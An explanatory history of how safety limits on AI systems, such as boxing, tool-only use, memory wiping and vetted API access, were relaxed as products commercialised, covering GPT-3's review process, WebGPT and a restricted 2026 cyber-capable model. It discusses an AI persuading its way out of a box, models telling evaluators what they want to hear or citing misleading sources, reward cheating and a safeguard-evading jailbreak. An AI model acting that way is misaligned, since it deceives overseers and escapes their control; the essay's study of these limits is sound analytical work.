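# How safety-motivated design limits on AI systems were relaxed as the systems became commercial products

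## The limits that were proposed and what each was meant to prevent

A design limit is a restriction that developers place on an AI system to make it safer, such as keeping it off the internet, wiping its memory between conversations, or letting it answer questions but take no actions. People worried about advanced AI were arguing about such limits by 2002, two decades before chatbots became a mass product. Some companies later built versions of these limits into their early systems, then removed or weakened many of them between 2020 and 2026 as the systems became large businesses. "Relaxation" and "erosion" both refer to this process, including the milder case in which a company turns a fixed limit into a setting that the user can change.

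In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI still described its models in terms that an early advocate of such limits would have recognised. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They thought it would be very hard to find a solution that keeps working at any level of capability, so they proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. They argued that language models suited this work partly because, out of the box, such models "aren't independent agents and thus don't pursue their own goals in the world". They added that the models "don't need unrestricted access to the internet" for this work.

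In those sentences, OpenAI described what alignment research requires and made no commitment about its products, such as keeping them passive and offline. Elsewhere on the same page, the company described a model it had already trained to browse the web and supply quotations and links, so that people could check facts more easily. It reported that people already preferred that model's answers to human ones on simple questions. This is compatible with its statement that alignment research did not need unrestricted browsing, but only barely, and mainly because of the word "unrestricted".

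### What a language model is, and where a limit attaches to it

A language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, a computer has the program predict each next word fragment in an enormous quantity of text, and slightly adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is poor. This trains the model to continue any text plausibly, but not to follow instructions. To address this, people compare or rate the model's answers in a second stage, and further training makes the answers they preferred more likely.

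That second stage commonly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI called reinforcement learning from human feedback its main technique for the models it had on the market in 2022. The company's InstructGPT models took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used in the first stage of training GPT-3, its best-known model at the time. People still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model a hundred times larger that had been through only the first stage.

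After training, the developer freezes the weights and lets people use the model. Fortune (2022) reported that in January 2022 OpenAI had a single commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let paying customers use GPT-3 from their own software. A customer's program sent text and got text back.

Everything beyond that exchange is ordinary software that engineers build around the model. To let a model search the web, they have it write its query in a fixed format. A separate program detects the query, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's next input. Persistent memory, which is information that a system keeps from one conversation or task and uses in later ones, can work similarly, with a program saving notes and inserting them into the next conversation. Engineers can also run the whole process in a loop, so that the model's output triggers an action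 and the result becomes new input. This lets a system that answered questions carry out tasks.

A company can add web access, memory or the power to act to an existing model in weeks, usually with further training so that the model uses them well, and can remove them just as fast. Relaxing a limit on training is harder to undo, because the effects of the training are in the model's weights and no setting removes them.

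A tool AI only gives information or advice and leaves every action to a person, while an agent pursues a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code or filling in web forms. This old distinction has become commercially important. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on other systems, and dates the sharp rise in their deployment to 2025.

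### Boxing

Boxing, the oldest of the limits, means keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world, above all from the internet. Its best-known early description comes from an opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. In his imaginary dialogue from 2002, one speaker suggests sealing the AI in hardware with a single channel of communication to its original programmers until they are convinced that it is safe. Boxing was meant to give the makers time to find out whether a system had the wrong goals before it could act on the world.

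The other speaker, who stands for Yudkowsky's own view, replies that the weak point is the person at the other end of the channel, because a mind much more capable than a human one would persuade that person to release it. To test the claim, Yudkowsky played the AI in private text chats of at least two hours with people who were certain they would never open the box. He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July, and offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if he failed. Under the protocol, the human player, or gatekeeper, had to decide to let him out. He could not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words or by offering a real-world bribe.

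Yudkowsky has since written that he did persuade a gatekeeper. But both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, and he himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that a determined person can sometimes persuade another in a chat window, but they are not a finding about machines. His dialogue also includes the concession that boxing might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, which later discussion has tended to omit. By OpenAI's own account, its products in 2022 were less intelligent than humans.

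A second argument against the box, which does not depend on persuasion, is that an AI is useful only if people act on its output. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI whose computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". To get a new technology out of it, somebody has to carry out its instructions. If the technology is beyond human invention, that person will not fully understand what she is doing, and the AI will be acting on the world through her. The argument is strong for a superintelligence that designs things nobody can check. It is much weaker for a model that drafts emails or finds bugs, because a competent reader can judge the output, so a box around such a model could have provided some safety while leaving the model useful.

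What researchers call an oracle is a design between the sealed box and the open internet. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They criticised each of the methods people might use to control such a system, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Their view was typical of expert opinion at the time. People who analysed boxing took it seriously but did not think it would be enough on its own.

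Engineers routinely use a simpler version of the box called a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without affecting other systems. A sandbox limits the damage from mistakes, so it is useful even to people who don't suspect the model of harmful intent.

### Advice without action

The Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, wanted to design an AI agent whose goals would be reliably good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the subject as a potential funder. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he objected that the group had skipped a safer option, which was not to build an agent at all.

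His example, in the part of the post that a reader republished as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes for distance and traffic, displays the best one, and stops. If he dislikes the route he changes the settings and looks at another. Nothing in the program gains from his taking its advice, so it has no reason to trick him. Karnofsky put the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one line of a two-line program:

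- Tool: (1) work out which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D; (2) show the user A, its likely effects, and the other actions that would also score well.
- Agent: (1) work out which action A would maximise P, given D; (2) carry out A.

The calculation in the first line is the same for the tool and the agent. Karnofsky argued that as long as programmers can separate the two lines, they can always write the tool's second line instead of the agent's, and he believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He distinguished a tool, which in his sense has no goals of its own, from a boxed AI. People who discussed oracles mostly pictured a boxed AI, meaning an agent that has its own goals and is restrained by force.

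The limit was meant to stop a system from carrying out a bad plan before a person had looked at it. It was also meant to prevent manipulation, since a system that only reports its calculation gains nothing by distorting the report. Karnofsky added that researchers could use a tool to test the goals they were considering giving an agent, and see what the agent would do, before they built it.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the label did less than it seemed to. In his view "correctly shaping math for a 'tool' isn't much easier" than doing so for an agent, though he did not deny that there might be some difference in safety. Another commenter pointed out that a big, complicated plan can do harm even if a human carries out every step, provided the human does not understand it. A systems administrator described his own habits. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does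 so reliably he gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. From question-answerer to tool to agent was, for him, a natural progression, and years of experience had not put an end to the surprises. (The writer Gwern made a fuller case in 2016 that tools tend to turn into agents, under the title *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.)

Friends had told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security against such people, since they were unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals. He was also willing to relax parts of the limit over time. A tool may need to gather more data, which is already a kind of action. He suggested gradually supervising this less, dropping particular steps of human review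 once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. So a company does not depart from his proposal merely by loosening a limit, though he wanted the evidence to come first.

The argument only partly fits the systems that companies went on to build. It holds for Karnofsky's second line, since the surrounding software determines whether a language model's output appears on a screen or triggers an action. But Google Maps lists routes with scores, so the user can see why one beat another, while a language model simply produces an answer. If the model's training rewarded answers that people liked, it favoured pleasing the reader, and Leike, Schulman and Wu warned in 2022 that models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". Keeping such a model to advice still prevents actions that no one has reviewed, but it does not guarantee that the advice is honest.

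### Memory and training

The case for wiping a system's memory between tasks owes most to Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he suggested that people think of advanced AI as systems that perform tasks for someone in bounded time and with bounded resources, rather than as a single mind. Drexler (2019) argued at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of specialised services, including services that develop new services, could together do anything a general superintelligence could, without requiring any single agent to hold all the knowledge or pursue goals across all the tasks.

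Developers can control an AI system's memory with little extra effort. A digital system's memory is a distinct physical thing, so engineers can separate the performance of one task from learning that builds up over many. Drexler's list of controls includes "Checkpoint/restart to control information retention", which means saving the system in a known state, letting it do a job, and then going back to the saved copy. The reasoning is that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have, and a component cannot pass on information it never received. This holds even if nobody understands how the system represents anything internally, which is useful because nobody fully understands this for neural networks.

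By the same reasoning, a commercial assistant that starts each conversation afresh cannot carry over a plan from the day before, build a profile of its user over months, or drift gradually from the behaviour its developers tested. Drexler did not have chatbots in mind, however, and he did not say that every system should forget. He presented the controls as a catalogue and said explicitly that including a measure did not imply that it would be necessary or sufficient. He also doubted how far commercial developers would accept confinement, and one section of the same report is titled "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed".

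The last of the four limits was to avoid long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the final result of a long task. Such rewards can strengthen methods that no one inspected or would have approved. The limit did not rule out all reinforcement learning. Drexler thought the technique was compatible with his services, though he accepted that systems trained with it could still be dangerous, and OpenAI was using it to make its models follow instructions.

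### Tegmark's list

By the spring of 2023 it was possible to write about some of these ideas in the past tense. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, did so in a magazine essay of 25 April. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, summed up what he called the conventional past wisdom on powerful AI as four things not to do:

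- Don't teach it to code, because that helps it to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, or malicious users will build it into their own programs.
- Don't start an arms race, which rewards speed of development over safety.

He added that the industry had violated all of them. OpenAI's record is enough to support his claim about the first three. Its August 2022 post mentions Codex, its model for writing code, and the model that browsed the web. The API that Fortune described was already the company's whole commercial business at the start of 2022. Whether there was an arms race is more a matter of judgement, though others saw one too.

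The list only partly overlaps with the older limits. Keeping a system off the internet is boxing. The rule about coding restricts what a model learns, the rule about the API restricts who may use it, and the rule about arms races applies to companies and governments rather than to the design of any system. The list does not mention tool-only use, memory or long-horizon training. More important, Tegmark did not name a company that had ever accepted the rules. The word "violating" is therefore misleading as history, since it suggests that the companies had once agreed to them, though it is a natural word for someone who thinks the rules were obviously right.

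### Proposals, design choices and defaults

Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, proposed tool AI in 2012. His proposal may have been good advice, but it bound nobody, so a company that sold agents in 2025 did not break a commitment by ignoring it. Yudkowsky described his AI box in order to argue against it, so it was not a proposal in the same sense.

A stated design choice differs in that the company itself says that it has restricted a system, or will restrict it, at least partly for safety. Examples include OpenAI's early rules on what customers could do with GPT-3 and Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development under certain conditions. When a company drops such a choice, outsiders can compare its new position with its earlier statements.

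Another kind of limit is the product default, which is how a system behaves when it ships. Google Maps, for example, displays a route but does not drive the car. The basic GPT-3 interface handled each request separately, because a model with frozen weights uses only the text it is given and nobody had yet built a way to save notes. A default may protect people very effectively even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Removing it removes that protection, so the effect is the same as relaxing a safety limit. But it would be wrong to say that the company abandoned a safety principle unless there is evidence that it held one.

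The categories are easy to confuse, and the sources sometimes mix them. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January workshop, labelled its model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It reported that AI systems did bounded tasks and recommended that they continue to. A reader could conclude that the industry had adopted a safety measure when it simply had not yet built anything else. OpenAI's two sentences from August 2022 could be misread in the same way. One, "Out of the box, they aren't independent agents", describes a default. The other, about the internet, gives an opinion about what a research programme needs, so neither commits the company to a design.

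A company can relax only a limit it has adopted, such as a stated design choice or a product default. Showing that a limit was relaxed therefore requires establishing exactly what it was, who adopted it, when it changed and what replaced it. Tegmark's rule against teaching AI to code does not meet the second requirement, because there is no sign that any major developer adopted it.

Most of the disagreement is about what replaced each limit. When companies removed a restriction, they usually added something in its place, such as filters, monitoring, requests for the user's approval, or a switch in the settings. How well a replacement works depends on what the original limit was meant to prevent. If a company connects a model to the web and has it ask permission before each purchase, the user can still review the purchase, much as Karnofsky wanted. But the permission request doesn't stop the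 model from sending the user's private data to a website while it looks for the best price. Isolating the model in a box would have prevented that.

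## Approval before use: OpenAI's GPT-3 rules and the return of restricted release

OpenAI's earliest safety limits on its language models governed who could have a model and what they could do with it. In 2020 it opened an API but required customers to get its approval before releasing their applications to the public. Even this would have broken one of the four rules on Tegmark's 2023 list, which was to offer no public API. OpenAI had dropped the approval requirement by the end of 2022. In April 2026 its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought back restricted release in a stricter form.

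### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, yet its better samples stayed coherent for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) stated that the company would not release the trained model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce fake posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the training data and training code.

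OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped at most to keep the number of groups doing so small at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

Staged release means starting with limited access and widening it once people have had time to study the effects. In May 2019 OpenAI published the second-smallest of GPT-2's four sizes and gave the two largest to chosen partners in AI and security research. It released the full model in November and reported what it and its partners had learned. In a study by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the next size down. A centre at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda,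 but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The newsletter item *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that by then OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had done the same in August. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, argued that suppressing access makes sense only for certain kinds of dangerous technology, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. The lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was not dangerous in this way, but it would also fit with the delay having prevented misuse. The replications favour the first explanation, because abusers with modest skills could have built the model themselves and apparently did not.

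### Why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, which it could not have taken back once published, and let customers send text to the model through its API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. A hosted service would reach smaller companies, because only big ones could have run models that large themselves. And because nobody could predict every use of the model, it seemed safer to start with narrow access that OpenAI could widen, or cut off if someone abused it.

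Revenue was among the stated reasons from the start, which was a change for OpenAI. When it announced an earlier investment from Microsoft, it had written that building a product "would mean changing our focus", a passage that TechTalks quoted back at the company after GPT-3 went on sale. In 2020, safety and revenue both favoured keeping the weights private, because controlling access let OpenAI cut off spammers and charge customers. The two reasons favoured different choices when OpenAI next had to decide how many customers to admit and how closely to check them.

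### The production review

Developers with access could experiment with GPT-3 privately, but an application built on it had to pass what OpenAI called a mandatory production review before going live. The reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be.

OpenAI gave particular weight to how open-ended an application was. An application that lets anyone enter any prompt and get back large amounts of text is close to the bare model under another company's name, so it can do nearly all the same harm. OpenAI suggested ways to narrow such applications, such as having a person check the output, restricting who could use them, filtering content, limiting topics, and capping the length of inputs and outputs.

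The example application in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, answers questions only from a file of answers that the developer has supplied. Under OpenAI's guidelines this was "almost-always approvable", though OpenAI still decided case by case. But in February 2021 OpenAI made clear that it would not allow applications that generated tweets or Instagram posts.

OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers if they used its content filter and accepted no more than a paragraph of text, which it defined as 150 tokens (word fragments), or roughly a hundred words. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked whether the cap applied to a user's whole text or to each request sent to the model. He concluded that he might split a 600-token text into four requests and still get approval. If he was right, the cap limited the text in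 each request but not the total text an application could process.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because it worried that the model would be used to write long misleading articles for influence operations. In past operations, people had written such articles by hand.

### The rules for chatbots

Chatbots got their own rules because they are open-ended almost by nature. OpenAI restricted them to "a clear business or user-value purpose", and a respondent writing for the company explained why in another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*. He or she quoted a list of possible harms from OpenAI's documentation:

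- false information on matters of safety or health, such as a wrong answer to someone who asks whether they are having a medical emergency
- racist, sexist or otherwise discriminatory views that users might come to believe
- distress to an individual, for example if the chatbot encourages self-harm, gambling or drug use
- incitement to violence
- injury or damage, if a developer connects the system to physical machinery.

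OpenAI also banned applications that misled users into thinking a human was replying, according to the guideline quoted in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*. OpenAI kept a version of that rule after the review ended. The 2024 edition of its *Usage policies* required chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious.

Some developers thought the chatbot rules were arbitrary. The person who started the thread was halfway through building a product when a rule change banned it. He argued that a game character will not mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and he suspected that the ban on "non-platonic" conversation was meant to spare OpenAI bad publicity. The published list does not mention romance, which gives his suspicion some support, although a company might reasonably think that attachment to a chatbot could lead to distress. Another developer in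 the thread was less sympathetic to the complaint. He had built a general chatbot on GPT-3 with the content filters switched off, and when he asked it whether a particular slur was racist, it said no.

### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI dismantled this system in about a year. The change log at the end of its *Usage policies* (2025) lists most of the steps by date, but not the end of the waiting list, which VentureBeat covered.

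| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | Ended the waiting list for GPT-3. Any developer in a supported country could sign up, but applications still needed review before launch. |
| 25 October 2022 | Let developers launch as soon as they had submitted an application, without waiting for approval, provided they followed the policies. |
| 9 November 2022 | Stopped requiring developers to register their applications at all. |
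| 30 November 2022 | Released ChatGPT to the public. |
| 15 February 2023 | Merged its rules on uses and its rules on content into one set of policies. |

In November 2021 OpenAI credited "safety progress" for the end of the GPT-3 waiting list. VentureBeat reported that the company had built a content filter, models that followed instructions better, and a question-answering service meant to be more truthful. OpenAI admitted that the filter had gaps, and it still banned all adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that OpenAI would continue to review applications before launch and monitor them afterwards. It did both for the next eleven months.

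OpenAI explained its thinking most fully the following March, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study of longer texts had shown that the caps on output had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company now thought short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater danger. OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

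OpenAI's handling of the length caps was close to what Karnofsky had suggested in 2012, which was to drop particular checks once experience had shown that it was safe. OpenAI tried the alternative on a small scale, found that the cap achieved little and relaxed it. The case for dropping approval altogether is much weaker. In the log, OpenAI explained the October change only as a move to "an outcomes-based approach", and the November change by saying that it would use automated and manual methods to find violations. It is hard to interpret the "hundreds" of abusers caught without some idea of how many OpenAI missed, or how many bad applications the reviewers had turned away.

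The volume of use is a simpler explanation, and the two could both be true. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers had access, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day. People can review 300 applications one at a time, but they would struggle with tens of thousands, and waiting for approval delays sales. OpenAI said in the same post that it wanted to avoid "excessive friction" for developers.

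The rules OpenAI changed in October and November 2022 applied to customers' applications, so OpenAI did not need to change them to release ChatGPT, which appeared 36 days after the end of approval. But ChatGPT was the kind of product its reviewers had been taught to worry about, a chatbot that anyone could use for any purpose, with no set topic. *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), written by a lawyer at the civil liberties group EPIC a week after ChatGPT's release, described the possible applications as nearly endless. It would have been odd for OpenAI to keep refusing to let customers build this kind of chatbot while offering one itself for free.

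### What monitoring misses

Reviewing an application before release and monitoring its output each catch problems that the other misses. Reviewers judge the application's design before anyone outside can use it. Monitors check the text the model has written, usually with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or spam.

Monitoring works better than prior approval against people who lie. Someone planning to flood the web with advertisements for fake medicine will not say so on a form, and a reviewer who approves a harmless-looking application does not know what it will be doing a month later. OpenAI learned about the medical spam from real use, which supports this. But some of the spam will have gone out before OpenAI closes the account.

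Approval works better when developers are honest but their designs are careless. The first harm on OpenAI's chatbot list is a wrong answer to a person who may be having a medical emergency. That answer could be polite and fluent, and a classifier built to detect hate, violence or sexual content would let it through. A reviewer who asks who the users are and what the developer will do when the model is wrong has at least a chance of spotting the problem. OpenAI conceded that it is difficult to classify individual outputs reliably, and harder to measure their effect on society.

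Ending registration also made monitoring harder, because developers no longer had to tell OpenAI what their applications were for, and whether a text is harmful can depend on the application. The same paragraph about drug doses might be fine in a tool for pharmacists but dangerous in one for teenagers.

Monitoring therefore replaced only part of what approval did. OpenAI covered some of the rest with written rules that developers must apply to themselves. Its 2025 policies forbid providing tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing or credit without human review. OpenAI still requires its own "review and approval" for one category, national security and intelligence work.

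### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to crash a system or break into it, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human guidance and often wrote attacks that used them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives some independent support. It calls the model a step up from earlier ones and reports a significant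 improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It said it hoped to eventually release models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

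That took nine weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that this was the same underlying model with safeguards around it. The system passes requests that touch on risky cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

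The two announcements are hard to reconcile. A discovery made in the week between them cannot explain the second, because Anthropic later said that outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The announcements may still be consistent, since the June 2 post asked for safeguards that were precise as well as strong, and Fable's were imprecise. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", which meant turning away some legitimate scientific and security work. Even so, a reader of the first post would not have expected the second so soon.

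Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and the company took both models offline for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards. It essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too.

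Anthropic said it did not think any developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring. For this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Like OpenAI in 2022, Anthropic relied partly on detection after the fact, but unlike OpenAI, it screened requests first and kept the unfiltered model for people it had vetted.

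The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic then widened access in steps, adding Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product in August and setting up three tiers of access for security professionals in October. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by late November the newest unrestricted version was still available only to vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, while the public could use the same model with safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2.

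The August arrangement resembled OpenAI's GPT-3 rules. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if a customer can receive only a particular output, such as a suggested patch. OpenAI had made the same distinction in 2020 between open-ended and constrained applications.

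### Why restricted release came back

One explanation for the restricted release is publicity. The newsletter item *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, when the company advertised the model's power by calling it too dangerous to release. The same item says Anthropic's caution may be justified. The methods were similar, but the evidence of danger was very different. OpenAI had listed possible misuses of GPT-2 and, nine months later, had no strong evidence that they had happened. Anthropic had found thousands of actual vulnerabilities before the announcement, and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June.

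There is also much more reason to check users before giving them access when a single misuse could do serious harm. A company that discovers a spammer after a thousand messages can still prevent the next million, but if it discovers an attacker after he has broken into a hospital's network, the worst may already have happened. Each week of delay in 2026 also gave software companies more time to repair flaws before attackers had the model, whereas the delay over GPT-2 mostly gave people time for discussion.

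That benefit was always going to be temporary. In April, Nolan (2026) raised the possibility in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that the real risks already existed. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

Government pressure helps explain why the restriction on Anthropic's model lasted in some form after June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Government pressure cannot explain the original decision in April, which Anthropic presented as its own, though the company had been discussing the model with US officials.

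Restricted release also suits the business better than it did in 2019. OpenAI earned nothing from the version of GPT-2 it held back, whereas Anthropic planned to charge its vetted users, which include some of the largest companies in the world, once their free credits ran out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for the leading developers to control their most capable hacking models while still selling them. Anthropic also sold a public version at twice the price of its Opus models. OpenAI's review of every GPT-3 application had slowed down the customers it most wanted. Anthropic vetted a few hundred organisations for access to one dangerous ability and could still sell the rest of the model to everybody else.

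## Internet access in OpenAI's products, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI's approval rules limited who could build on GPT-3 and what they could build. A second protection was that GPT-3, by default, only exchanged text with its users and could not look anything up or send anything anywhere. OpenAI first connected the model to the web in a research project in December 2021. In March 2023 it gave ChatGPT a browser that could only read pages and an offline environment for running code. By mid-2025 it was selling an agent that could fill in forms and buy things, and users of its coding agent could turn on internet access.

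### WebGPT

GPT-3 tended to invent facts when a question called for obscure knowledge, so in the WebGPT research project, OpenAI trained it to use a text-only browser and look for answers the way a person would. The model received a question and a summary of what the browser was showing, and replied with a command such as "Search", "Find in page" or "Quote". Once it had collected enough passages from web pages, it wrote an answer that cited them.

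OpenAI first trained the model to copy people who had used the same browser to answer questions, then improved its answers with human feedback, using much the same methods as for its earlier models. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, people preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. It did less well on questions designed to test for common misconceptions, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources.

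OpenAI did not expect citations to remain a reliable way to check the model's claims. It warned that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that people found convincing even if those sources misrepresented the evidence, and it had already seen signs of this.

OpenAI also wrote that web access created "new risks at train time". The browser could only send queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine and follow existing links, but even following a link can have side effects. A badly built website may delete a file or log somebody out when a visitor opens an address. During training, a model tries many things, some of them strange, before anybody has tested the finished version. OpenAI judged that GPT-3 was nowhere near capable enough to exploit such effects dangerously, but added that "these risks increase with model capability" and that it was working on internal safeguards.

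### The 2022 argument over WebGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was close to the worst direction AI development could take, at least in terms of immediate risk. He agreed that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but he worried about combining a browser with reinforcement learning, because the training rewards a model for acting effectively in a place where actions can have permanent effects and people struggle to supervise them. He expected the project mainly to lead more people to try the same thing. He also pointed out that many plans for using AI safely depend on wiping a system's memory between tasks, which achieves little if the system can leave information for itself on the internet.

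Jacob Hilton, who had led the project, replied that he had wanted to make models more truthful and to find ways of supervising them on questions that people cannot easily check. His case against boxing had three steps:

1. The more capable a model is, the less access to the outside world it needs in order to do harm.
2. A box therefore makes a meaningful difference to safety only if it is very tight.
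3. A very tight box imposes large costs on research, and these are hard to justify.

He added that working with weak models on the web would reveal problems while the stakes were low, and would give the company practice in dealing with them. But he thought people should consider carefully before crossing one line, which was training models on tasks that require real side effects in the world.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, believed that most of the danger comes from how intelligent a model is and that web access adds little. He argued that a company makes things worse if it keeps its model offline and then has to build a more intelligent one to get the same work done. He preferred a less intelligent model with more freedom to do useful things. He also thought that if a successor to WebGPT found a way to cheat on its training reward, people would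 learn a great deal with almost no harm done. In answer to Habryka's point about reinforcement learning, he noted that WebGPT's reward came from people's judgments of its answers and browsing, and did not depend on any long-run effect the model had on the internet.

Habryka did not accept the second of Hilton's steps, arguing that even a loose restriction can make it harder for a model to build a detailed picture of the world or learn to manipulate people. He also said that refusing to box a system because boxing is expensive was exactly the attitude he feared from a leading company. Another participant objected that Christiano was treating intelligence as a single quantity, when developers might want a model that knows a lot about its task and very little about anything else.

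### Two limits in the plugins post

In March 2023, seven months after writing that alignment research did not need unrestricted internet access, OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web. It announced plugins, tools that ChatGPT could use during a conversation, and said users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI ran two itself, a web browser and a code interpreter, and named WebGPT among the work that had motivated the browser. Companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable supplied others.

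ChatGPT's browser could make only GET requests, the kind an ordinary browser sends to open a page. Submitting a form, posting a comment or paying for something normally takes a different kind of request, usually POST, which includes data for the website to act on. ChatGPT could therefore read an airline's timetable but could not buy a ticket on the airline's site. OpenAI wrote that the rule "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks, and that transactions created more opportunities for security problems.

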